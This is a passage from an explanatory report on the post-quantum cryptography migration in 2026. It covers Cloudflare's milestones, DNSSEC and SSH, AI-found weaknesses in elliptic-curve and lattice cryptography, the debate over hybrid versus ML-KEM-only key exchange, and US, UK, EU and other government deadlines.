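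Certificate Transparency can help by exposing downgrade certificates. Westerbaan proposes marking whether a classical certificate is for an old server or for old browsers visiting an upgraded server. A shop with a post-quantum certificate could then search the logs for certificates that falsely mark its server as old. Today's logs would not be enough after Q-Day, because an attacker could forge the logs' signatures too and never submit the certificate. *MTC Use Cases* (Gray, 2026) lists post-quantum transparency as one of the main benefits of MTCs for this reason. However, transparency only detects an attack, and a customer could lose money before the shop notices.

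After an organisation turns off the old cryptography, it still has to replace the passwords and access tokens that passed through the old system. An attacker may already have them, and the new certificates won't stop somebody who logs in with a valid password. A password changed earlier, while the server still accepts the old cryptography, could leak in the same way.

### Cloudflare's milestones

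In April, Cloudflare set dates for adding post-quantum authentication to its products. It met the first one on time:

| Connection | Date set in April 2026 | Status in the latest available record |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare to customers' origin servers | Mid-2026 | Available since 17 June 2026 |
| Visitors to Cloudflare | Mid-2027 | Planned with MTCs, trial with classical signatures |
| Cloudflare One, for company networks | Early 2028 | Not yet available in September 2026 |
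| All products | 2029 | Not complete in September 2026 |

Cloudflare's *Post-quantum ML-DSA certificates for Authenticated Origin Pulls and Custom Origin Trust Store* (2026) announced support for post-quantum authentication between Cloudflare and its customers' origin servers. In *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported*, Valenta and Guthrie explain why this connection could adopt it first. Cloudflare and its customer already have a relationship, so the customer can create its own certificate authority and doesn't need intermediate certificates or public logs. Each side then sends two ML-DSA-44 signatures and one key, about 6,200 bytes. Cloudflare also reuses each connection for many visitors' requests, which spreads the overhead across them.

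Customers must set this up themselves by creating the certificates, uploading them to Cloudflare, and removing the classical authorities from the list that Cloudflare trusts for their server. If they leave a classical authority on the list, an attacker can still use a downgrade attack. The milestone therefore means that post-quantum authentication is available to customers, but it is weak evidence of how many use it.

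The work also caused an outage for a few customers. Cloudflare had put off updating the cryptographic library in its origin service for four years, and needed the new version to get ML-DSA. The new version also added stricter checks unrelated to quantum computers. Despite weeks of testing, the update rejected some customers' technically invalid RSA certificates on 10 June, and Cloudflare had to undo it and patch it. Other organisations that have neglected their software are likely to have similar problems.

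Cloudflare can be ready by mid-2027, but its milestone for visitors also depends on Chrome launching public MTCs on schedule. Chrome's opt-in protection against downgrades isn't due until the third quarter, so visitors could have post-quantum certificates for some months before those certificates protect them.

In September, Cloudflare listed post-quantum signatures as "not yet" available for its internal network, Tunnel, e-mail and every connection in Cloudflare One that it tracks separately. Cloudflare controls both ends of several of these connections, so it can add post-quantum signatures to those without waiting for MTCs.

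### Code signing, SSH keys and DNSSEC

Size is much less of a problem for code signing. An ML-DSA-44 signature adds about 0.005% to a 50-megabyte software update. The difficulty is getting devices to require the new signature and reject the old one, particularly if they have a permanent key. Goldberg and Voci advise organisations to start identifying their code-signing systems now, because these have some of the longest dependency chains.

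SSH login keys usually don't need an outside authority, because each server keeps its own list of the public keys it accepts. An administrator can add a post-quantum key once the software at both ends supports it, but must also find and delete the old keys. A large company can collect thousands of old keys on forgotten machines.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into numerical addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures so that an attacker can't forge the answers. In September 2026 Cloudflare's public DNS service, 1.1.1.1, began checking ML-DSA-44 signatures. In *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC*, Neuteboom and Westerbaan explain that most DNS answers have to fit in one packet of about 1,200 to 1,400 bytes. One ML-DSA-44 signature is too big for that, so the service has to repeat the query over a slower kind of connection.

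DNSSEC is also open to downgrade attacks, because its rules normally let a resolver accept an answer if any one of its signatures is valid. The 1.1.1.1 resolver is stricter and rejects answers that have only a classical signature if the parent zone lists a post-quantum key for the domain.

Signing a domain's DNS records with ML-DSA protects the domain only if every level above it has also switched. For a shop at a .com address, those levels are the .com registry and the DNS root. An attacker who broke the root's key could forge DNS answers for any domain. The root has not yet adopted ML-DSA. If it does, DNS services everywhere will have to install its new key.

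## Weaknesses AI has found in current and post-quantum cryptography

Until late 2026, the case for migrating depended on when somebody would build a CRQC. Then AI companies reported that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, which made replacing it more urgent. In the same week, Anthropic published a result about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA that raised a doubt about these newer algorithms.

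### The December disclosures

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The joint statement, which the NSA published, does not name the companies or the algorithms. After consulting the companies, the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they asked industry to upgrade quickly because AI is improving fast. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, as calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

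Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government the same day. In the two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), the companies support moving to NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible" and promise to help, but they set no date. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, as confirming that the company had received a briefing and telling people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

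British officials confirmed the existence of a previously undisclosed discovery about cryptography in use the next day, and they too saw "no immediate threat". According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the US had briefed the British agency, which considers the discovery new and valid.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the source and said that each had independently discovered weaknesses in part of the internet's current cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the algorithms. Unlike a software bug, they affect every correct implementation, and the remedy is a longer key or a different algorithm. The companies said NIST's post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. They didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact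 dates of the discoveries.

Both companies are moving their own migration up from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. That is about two years ahead of Google's and Microsoft's deadlines. A costly change of plan is better evidence of concern than a public statement. However, Chrome's schedule for post-quantum certificates may keep both companies from finishing their public websites by mid-2027.

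Google DeepMind had announced a narrower result in early November. Its AI agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). One concerns older protections on signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. These keys are half as long as a typical RSA key today, so the result mostly matters for old equipment.

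### Which algorithms have the weaknesses

The NSA published an advisory alongside the joint statement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes it as aimed mainly at classified and military systems and their contractors. The advisory lists algorithms that operators should look for, including the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA. Valsorda (2026) infers from this list, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that P-256 and X25519 are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

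Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident. Earlier NSA guidance already specified the larger curve P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same list with or without a new attack. He guesses that the NSA is in a hurry because AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly its systems change. Federal agencies had until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, and nearly 17 years later NIST still finds unsigned federal domains.

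Hurst is right that the list alone proves little, but there are other hints of a weakness in the curves. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Schneier has written that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if any attack beats its intended strength, even an impractical one. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. The Financial Times also reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). A weakness in 256-bit curves is therefore more likely than one in RSA, but the public evidence for it is an inference, an anonymous source and a press report.

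Outsiders can't check the findings. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. A claim that an attack has merely become faster is harder to verify. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. Google published a zero-knowledge proof with its March estimate, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published nothing comparable. Soghoian adds that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

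### A reason to migrate without a quantum computer

Valsorda thinks the undisclosed attack is classical, meaning it runs on ordinary computers. A faster quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat today without a large advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies mentioned no such advance. The companies haven't confirmed that the attack is classical, but their new dates are consistent with that, since they would have less reason to hurry to finish by mid-2027 if an attacker still had to build a CRQC first.

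A classical attack would change the calculation of a deadline, which so far has depended only on *F*(*t*), the chance that a CRQC exists by date *t*. Let *C*(*t*) be the chance that by the same date somebody can break the same keys with ordinary computers. If the two are independent, the chance that the old keys are unsafe by then is

1 − (1 − *F*(*t*))(1 − *C*(*t*))

If a sceptic puts the chance of a CRQC by the end of 2029 at 1% and the chance of a practical classical attack by then at 3% (an invented figure), the total risk is about 4%. A bank that accepts a 1% risk then has to finish migrating well before the end of 2029, even if the bank is certain that quantum computers are decades away.

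The owner of a slow-clock quantum computer would have to limit the number of targets, but an attacker with a classical method could rent more computers, limited only by the cost per key, which isn't public. Valsorda suggests that the phrase "immediate and widespread" may not rule out an attack that already works but that few organisations could afford, and that would spread if somebody improved it.

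Keeping the methods secret gives defenders some time, but probably not much. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and they point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too. They haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. If the weaknesses are the same, a third laboratory is more likely to find them soon.

Former NSA official Rob Joyce thinks people are reading too much into the advisories, and calls the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. This is sound advice for most organisations, since nobody has reported an attack on real traffic. Britain's cybersecurity chief, Richard Horne, also still recommends a "measured approach" for most users, Otto reports.

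### The lattice papers

The result about post-quantum cryptography is public and much easier to assess. Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, two weeks after sharing drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company used unreleased Claude models for the research. Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the weaknesses in current cryptography are unrelated to these papers.

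One paper describes a quantum algorithm from Anthropic for problems on structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. A structured lattice follows a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes keys short and computation fast. Unstructured lattices lack this pattern, so their keys are larger and slower to use, but an attacker may have less to exploit. Cryptographers knew that the pattern was a possible weakness. The most practical attacks made essentially no use of it, but Anthropic's algorithm exploits it. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

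Anthropic said it found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. So the result applies only to attackers with a quantum computer and targets that use structured lattices.

### What an asymptotic result means for real keys

The new algorithm is faster than older attacks only asymptotically, meaning once keys become large enough. An asymptotic result describes how an attack's running time grows with the size of the problem, but doesn't give the running time at any particular size.

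Invented formulas show how the two can come apart. Suppose the best known attack on some system takes 2<sup>*n*/4</sup> steps for a key of size *n*, and a mathematician finds one that takes 2<sup>10(log<sub>2</sub> *n*)²</sup> steps:

| Size *n* | Steps with the old attack | Steps with the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>640</sup> |
| 1,024 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>1,000</sup> |
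| 4,096 | 2<sup>1,024</sup> | 2<sup>1,440</sup> |
| 8,192 | 2<sup>2,048</sup> | 2<sup>1,690</sup> |
| 65,536 | 2<sup>16,384</sup> | 2<sup>2,560</sup> |

The new attack is faster only above a size of about 6,400, where both attacks take around 2<sup>1,600</sup> steps, too many for either to ever finish. At size 256 it is slower by a factor of 2<sup>576</sup>, so it does not weaken keys of that size. However, making *n* larger would add far less security than a designer would have expected.

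Anthropic's algorithm has the same general rate of growth as the new attack in this example. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives this rate as *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>, or quasi-polynomial, where *n* is the size of each structured component. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, *n* is always 256, and the standards reach higher security levels by using more components. ML-KEM-512 has two, ML-KEM-768 three and ML-KEM-1024 four. The computation needed for Anthropic's attack also rises steeply with the number of components, so the larger sizes still give more protection against it.

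The group estimates that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations, a 302-digit number, against even the smallest versions of both standards. Bellovin writes that an attacker would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. By comparison, Google's designs for breaking an elliptic-curve key need at most 90 million Toffoli gates, or about 2<sup>26</sup>.

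### How cryptographers read the result

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, formed in late November amid rumours that an AI laboratory had broken widely used encryption. It recommends continuing the migration, because delay would prolong the use of algorithms that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack needs. But the group expects the attack to improve soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will make real keys easier to break.

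Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits advises people who already use ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA to do nothing for now (*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). The lattices in these standards have components of size 256, 512 or 1,024, which are far too small for the new algorithm to help. He still wants cryptographers to reassess the strength of all three standards, and expects this to take weeks or months.

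On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic calls ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of "the strongest public key algorithms available", but says its findings make it somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run.

Valsorda takes some comfort from the papers because they show that AI laboratories are attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that these results are the best they have found. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the laboratories tried, so the review group asks them to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. Even a thorough search shows only what current models can find, and models are improving quickly.

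The review group also mentions recent classical attacks on structured lattices, with running times that grow slightly more slowly than exponentially. These attacks rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. They and Anthropic's paper are theoretical advances from different directions, so together they give a stronger reason to prepare alternatives than either would alone, though neither makes it possible to read encrypted messages today.

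### The danger of replacing too fast

The day after the NSA's advisory, Schneier (2026) wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that he was surprised the agency wanted to move so quickly, because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. By Bellovin's count, mathematicians have studied factoring, which RSA relies on, for about 350 years. NIST's competition for replacements only began in 2016.

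In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to Green, the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. No production system was at risk, and the same work weakened only a shortened version of AES. The HAWK result shows why cryptographers test designs for years before anyone depends on them. It also shows that AI can speed up that testing, which is useful if it happens before deployment.

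Rushed changes can cause harm even if the algorithms are sound. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of the Y2K repairs, the worldwide effort before 2000 to fix software that stored years as two digits, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed migration costs more and can take important systems down. Ryan thinks that users who hurriedly change keys or settings because of the lattice papers are more likely to lose secrets through a mistake than through the new attack.

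The objection is strongest for an organisation that would replace a trusted algorithm with a new one. It is much weaker for encryption, because a hybrid keeps the old algorithm and an attacker has to break both. Suppose an organisation estimates a 10% chance that somebody can break its elliptic curve by some date, and a 5% chance that somebody can break ML-KEM. If the two are independent, the chance that an attacker can break the hybrid is 0.5%. AI makes independence doubtful, since a model strong enough to break one might also break the other. But the chance of breaking both can't be higher than 5%, so the organisation is still no worse off than with ML-KEM alone.

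After Q-Day, the hybrid's security depends entirely on ML-KEM. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, it could depend entirely on ML-KEM even without a quantum computer, because the hybrid in nearly all browsers uses X25519. One set of AI findings may thus weaken the classical half of the hybrid, and a separate set gives a distant reason to worry about the post-quantum half. The IETF's specification also defines a hybrid of P-384 and ML-KEM-1024, which is stronger in both halves but slower and less widely available.

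Larger keys are another precaution. The review group advises users to choose the highest security level that each application can support. Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds 864 bytes to a handshake, which would make little difference to most websites. The extra margin would protect against a moderate improvement in attacks, but not against a discovery that made the whole family of lattice problems easy to solve.

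Crypto-agility limits the damage if a replacement algorithm fails. It works best for signatures, because an organisation can stop further forgeries by quickly installing a new algorithm and rejecting the old one. It can't protect traffic that has already been recorded, so encryption needs a good algorithm from the start. Devices with a permanent verification key don't benefit from agility, so their manufacturers have the most reason to choose conservatively.

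### Hybrids or ML-KEM alone

Cryptographers disagree about whether to keep the elliptic curve alongside ML-KEM. The IETF has standardised hybrids for TLS in RFC 10024, but in 2025 its TLS working group also took up a draft for ML-KEM alone. Daniel Bernstein, who forecast a secret CRQC by 2029, was among the draft's most persistent opponents.

Supporters of using ML-KEM alone want a simpler design. A hybrid adds code that somebody has to write, test and certify, and its users will probably have to migrate again later to remove the elliptic curve. Some buyers also have to follow rules that allow only particular algorithms. The draft would give them a common specification, and nobody else would have to use it.

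Opponents reply that keeping the curve adds protection with very little overhead. X25519 accounts for 64 of the 2,336 bytes that the browser and server exchange for the common hybrid, or less than 3%, and every browser already has the code. The curve protects against unexpected mathematical attacks on ML-KEM and against mistakes in new ML-KEM software, which has had far less testing. Bernstein objects to giving up that protection for so small a saving. Opponents also worry that an optional standard can become the default if large buyers demand it.

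The NSA is the most important of those buyers. Its rules for national security systems, called CNSA 2.0, allow only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as general-purpose algorithms, in their largest sizes. The agency had long discouraged hybrids because they are more complex. Many cryptographers distrust that advice because the NSA also breaks codes, and if it knew of a flaw in ML-KEM, it would benefit from others using ML-KEM alone. There is no public evidence that it knows of such a flaw.

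In its December advisory, the NSA told operators who need a hybrid to follow RFC 10024. Valsorda thinks the agency broke with all its previous recommendations because X25519MLKEM768 is the quickest option to deploy. He also thinks the change supports the NSA's claim that it had opposed hybrids only for simplicity. The change may be smaller than he suggests, since Wickramasinghe and colleagues had already found that US guidance permitted hybrids without recommending them, and the advisory does the same.

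The case for hybrids on the public internet is now stronger. Websites already use them with almost no overhead, and the lattice papers make an unexpected weakness in ML-KEM seem somewhat more plausible. ML-KEM alone makes more sense on a closed network where one authority chooses all the equipment and can require the largest keys. Even there, its main advantage is simplicity, and an operator that uses it without a hybrid gives up its only protection if somebody breaks ML-KEM before Q-Day.

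The same choice applies to signatures. OpenSSH 10.6 supports login keys that combine ML-DSA-44 with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, and Valsorda recommends them. But Ed25519 is also a 256-bit system, so this pairing has the same possible weakness as the browsers' hybrid.

### Standards based on other mathematics

The review group encourages hybrid combinations "based on different mathematical foundations", which could mean two post-quantum algorithms. This is broader than the debate about hybrids at the IETF. A hybrid of ML-KEM and a post-quantum algorithm from another family would still have two working parts after Q-Day, whereas a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve algorithm would have only ML-KEM.

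The group strongly recommends that NIST and other bodies give priority to more varied designs, even less efficient ones, but few are ready. FN-DSA, the next signature standard, won't add much variety, because it also uses structured lattices and Ryan lists it among the algorithms that Anthropic's result could concern. The hash-based SLH-DSA is an alternative, but its smallest signature takes 7,856 bytes, more than three times as much as ML-DSA-44's. Five of them would add over 39,000 bytes to an ordinary web handshake. Signatures this large are impractical for a website but acceptable for a car's firmware update.

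Unstructured lattices look more secure after Anthropic's papers. The review group calls the findings "meaningful evidence" that mainstream unstructured-lattice systems resist quantum attacks. These systems would protect against an attack that exploits algebraic structure, but a general advance against lattices could weaken them along with ML-KEM. HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, would be a more independent backup.

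Every additional standard also gives developers more to implement and maintain, and two products that choose different algorithms may not be able to connect, as happened with IPsec. A reasonable compromise is to use one algorithm by default and keep a tested alternative installed. Organisations can already do this for signatures with SLH-DSA, but for encryption they have to wait for HQC.

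## Government deadlines

In June 2026 the United States brought forward the 2035 deadline for its most sensitive civilian systems. The new deadlines are the end of 2030 for encryption and the end of 2031 for authentication. Other federal systems still have until 2035. Britain has kept the timetable it published in 2025, even after the NSA's warning in December.

### Executive Order 14412

The White House's order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), which President Trump signed on 22 June, sets deadlines for two groups of federal systems. The first is high-value assets, which the government formally designates. Goldberg and Voci give the example of a database with millions of federal employees' records. The second is high-impact systems, where a leak, a false change to the data or an outage could do severe harm, such as causing deaths. Both groups must use post-quantum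 key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031.

Goldberg and Voci warn that the extra year for signatures is short, so agencies have to work on both migrations at once. Public federal websites also can't rely on post-quantum certificates until browsers accept them, and that depends on companies the government doesn't control. If Chrome opens its new root store to more certificate authorities in the third quarter of 2027, as planned, agencies will have a little over four years before the signature deadline.

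The order doesn't bind state and local governments, universities or private companies, and it excludes national security systems, which follow separate NSA rules. It sets no deadline for owners of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and electricity companies, but the agencies that oversee each sector must help them with their migration plans. The order provides no money, so agencies must carry it out with the funds they have. Otto quotes Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells certificate software, as saying that infrastructure operators without enough money or staff will find the change hardest.

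Many more organisations could come under the order through federal purchasing. The council that writes the purchasing rules has until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The order doesn't define a covered contractor, and the proposal has to go through public comment before it binds anyone. Goldberg and Voci think this may be the most influential part of the order, because a vendor that upgrades a product for the government will usually sell the same product to banks and small businesses. Skadden's *New Executive Orders and Government Strategy* (2026) advises contractors, subcontractors and cloud providers to start preparing now, for example by checking their suppliers' post-quantum plans.

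The contractors' deadline is a year before the agencies' deadline for signatures. Goldberg and Voci see this as deliberate, since agencies can migrate only if the products they buy support the new algorithms. This order works only if the final rule keeps the contractors' date and covers the right suppliers.

NIST also has to start a trial migration of some of its own systems by 19 December and finish it by the end of 2027. That would give other agencies a worked example three years before their first deadline.

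### The OMB memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and technology, issued its instructions two days after the order in memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). The memorandum adds to the order's two groups any other system with highly sensitive data and any system that an agency considers particularly vulnerable to a CRQC. All of these systems have the same deadlines, 2030 for key establishment and 2031 for signatures.

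Vought suggests that agencies include login systems based on public-key cryptography and systems whose data will still be sensitive to the agency's mission in 2030. The second suggestion could cover many systems, because many of an agency's current records will still matter in four years. But each agency decides which of its systems qualify, so one with a small budget can keep its list short.

The memorandum also covers the systems that the order leaves out, which agencies should migrate by 2035, taking into account the risk and whether suitable products are available to buy. The order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030 only for encryption on the priority systems, though Otto reports that it did so for the whole federal transition.

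The difference affects how much recorded traffic is exposed. Suppose Q-Day comes at the end of 2032 and an agency's data must stay secret for five years. A priority system that finishes migrating at the end of 2030 exposes three years of traffic, from 2028 to 2030. An ordinary system that finishes at the end of 2035 exposes eight years, from 2028 to 2035. An adversary with enough capacity could read traffic from the last three of those years almost as soon as the agency sent it.

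Agencies have to plan the work in five phases:

1. In 2026 and 2027 they make inventories, assess risks and appoint the people responsible.
2. In 2027 and 2028 they run pilots and migrate some priority systems early.
3. From 2028 to 2030 they move the priority systems to post-quantum key establishment.
4. In 2031 they move the same systems to post-quantum signatures.
5. By 2035 they migrate the rest.

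Each agency had to submit its plan by 22 October 2026. The overall aim is to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. The White House set a similar goal in 2022, with a deadline of 2035. Both goals leave room for exceptions because they call only for what is feasible.

Agencies must also support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030, a date set by an earlier executive order. The hybrid that browsers use works only with TLS 1.3, so an agency that waits until then will have less than 12 months to turn on post-quantum encryption for its priority websites. Vought tells agencies to prioritize replacing or retiring any system that can support neither post-quantum cryptography nor a hybrid.

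Vought allows hybrids but calls them "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". That may be true of an agency's custom software, but most browser traffic already uses a hybrid, so the description fits it poorly.

### NIST's final transition plan

NIST published the final version of its transition plan on 27 October 2026, almost two years after the draft. Moody and colleagues write that the plan supports the executive order and the OMB memorandum.

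The main change is that the final version deprecates P-256 and RSA keys larger than 2048 bits after 2030, as well as keys of 112-bit strength. Mondaq's *Migrating From Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography* describes a draft that would have deprecated only the 112-bit keys, so an agency could have moved from RSA-2048 to P-256 and used it until 2035 without any warning from NIST.

This removes the incentive to spend money moving from one vulnerable algorithm to another. The change was also timely if the AI laboratories have found a weakness in 256-bit curves, though NIST announced the change five weeks before the agencies disclosed any such findings.

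In March, Regenscheid (2026), who co-wrote the plan, still presented 2035 as the proposed date for disallowing quantum-vulnerable algorithms. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the plan's final version keeps that date and adds the federal milestones of 2030 and 2031.

Federal agencies need cryptographic products that have passed official tests under a standard called FIPS 140. Ivezic reports that NIST's final plan also confirms a way for hybrid key exchange, which most browsers already support, to pass these tests. Without it, an agency might have had to choose between following the testing rules and using hybrids.

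### National security systems

National security systems include classified networks, intelligence agencies' communications and military command systems. They follow the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules, whose deadlines the agency set in 2022. According to OODA Loop's *NSA Sets 2035 Post Quantum Cryptography Deadline*, routers and virtual private networks should adopt the new algorithms by 2030, and browsers, servers and cloud services should use only those algorithms by 2033.

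The purchasing rule takes effect earlier, on 1 January 2027. Otto reports that new equipment for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from that date. Starting with purchases makes sense because military equipment can stay in service for decades.

A classified server can have until 2033, two years longer than a civilian high-value system, but by then it must use only the new algorithms. The executive order that sets the 2031 civilian deadline requires a "transition", which could mean much less.

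Steven Bellovin warns on SMBlog that the NSA's "threat model is probably not your threat model". The agency has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while he doesn't mind if somebody reads his Amazon purchases that far in the future. His argument is a good reason for an ordinary business not to copy the NSA's rules in full, but a weaker reason to ignore the agency's warning about signatures, because a forged software update can harm a company that has no long-lived secrets.

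### The NSA advisory of 2 December

The NSA published its advisory 30 days before the purchasing rule takes effect. It was partly responding to the weaknesses that AI companies had found in existing cryptography. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, lists its six steps:

1. Make an inventory of where the organisation uses cryptography.
2. Move TLS services to TLS 1.3 with approved settings.
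3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust, the keys that a system relies on to check all the others.
4. Replace or reconfigure certificates and code signing.
5. Update software and firmware to turn on post-quantum cryptography.
6. Decide what to do about systems that can't be upgraded, and monitor the network for weak cryptography that remains.

The inventory should record which algorithm each system uses for key establishment, signatures and certificates. Valsorda points out that the NSA also sets minimum sizes for classical root keys. It requires 3,072-bit RSA or P-384, but allows RSA-2048 where old equipment needs it. He reads this as an admission that some operators can't move their certificates to ML-DSA within weeks. A larger classical key might protect against attacks from ordinary computers, but would do little against a CRQC.

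In its accompanying press release, the NSA also told operators to include the CNSA 2.0 requirements in their purchases and ensure that new equipment has enough memory and processing power for later algorithm changes. It emphasized firmware signatures.

In *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), Mark Dalton, writing for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, objects to the word "immediate". He calls most of the list a phased modernisation of infrastructure that will take months or years. An operator can change some TLS settings at once, but the certificates in step 4 have to wait for the certificate authorities in step 3. Dalton distinguishes "immediately begin" from "immediately finish", and fears that managers who read the advisory the second way will install algorithms on equipment that can't handle them and cause outages.

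Dalton also argues that the work should have started long ago, and he is right, because the operators of national security systems had known the CNSA 2.0 dates for four years. But he is wrong that any agency that needed an advisory to start its inventory had already ignored the executive order and the OMB memorandum. Both documents exclude national security systems, which are the ones the advisory addresses.

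Much of step 4 seems to remain. Shachar Hirshberg, chief executive of the security company Artemis, told gHale that 95% of the certificates the company sees at its customers still use RSA-2048, and none are post-quantum. These customers may not be typical, but even a well-run organisation couldn't replace most of its certificates in a few weeks.

Hurst gives a more sympathetic reading. He imagines a government buyer asking a vendor how to change the algorithm that checks a device's firmware. If that would mean replacing the whole circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. With a public advisory, the buyer can more easily defend the requirement for a changeable algorithm inside their own organisation, and every vendor learns at once that it should move the work up its schedule. "Immediate" is therefore the right word for purchases, since each unsuitable device bought this month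 adds to the later work, but not for replacing a network's certificates. The NSA could have avoided much of the confusion by separating the two.

The advisory also reached many people it wasn't written for. A hospital administrator who saw the headline would have had trouble telling that the NSA's instructions were for classified systems. Soghoian thinks the lack of solid information caused panic, and he argues that NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, should speak for the government on this subject instead of the NSA.

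### Dates in other countries

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the American advisory by pointing organisations back to its 2025 timetable. According to Hurst, the priority is for organisations with high-value data, critical systems or complicated dependencies to finish their most important migration work by 1 January 2031. The timetable allows until 2035 for the rest. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, wants organisations with sensitive data to speed up, and suggests that they adopt the centre's recommended TLS settings now and ask their cloud providers about their plans. The American position for civilian systems is similar, with an earlier date for priority work than for everything else.

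In June 2025, EU member states agreed on a roadmap to migrate high-risk systems by the end of 2030 and medium-risk ones by the end of 2035. National authorities have to turn this into their own rules or advice. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a list from the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, shows that some were still at an early stage. In February 2026, Belgium's national strategy was not due until later that year.

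Australia has the strictest deadline outside the United States. According to GSMA, its deadline for completing the transition is 2030, with no later date for less important systems. Canada's 2025 roadmap gives federal departments until the end of 2031 for high-priority systems and until the end of 2035 for the rest. Japan's government chose 2035 as its general target in November 2025. The Australian, Canadian, Japanese and EU dates all predate the March papers and may have changed since.

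| Body | Applies to | Encryption date | Authentication date | Changed since March 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, Executive Order 14412 | Federal high-value and high-impact systems | End of 2030 | End of 2031 | Yes, previously 2035 |
| OMB, priority systems | The same, plus other sensitive or vulnerable federal systems | End of 2030 | End of 2031 | Yes, previously 2035 |
| OMB, remaining systems | Other civilian federal systems | 2035 | 2035 | No |
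| US purchasing rule | Covered contractors, once the rule is final | End of 2030 | End of 2030 | Yes, new |
| NIST | Federal users of RSA and elliptic curves | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | The same | Partly, stronger keys now deprecated after 2030 |
| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | National security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027, existing uses 2030 to 2033 | The same | No |
| UK NCSC | Advice to all organisations | Priority work by 1 January 2031, the rest by 2035 | The same | No |
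| EU member states | Advice to national authorities | High-risk systems by end of 2030, medium-risk by end of 2035 | The same | Date from June 2025 |
| Australia | Users of the government's security guidance | 2030 | 2030 | Date from February 2026 |
| Canada | Federal departments | Priority systems by end of 2031, the rest by end of 2035 | The same | Date from 2025 |
| Japan | Government agencies | 2035 | 2035 | Date from November 2025 |

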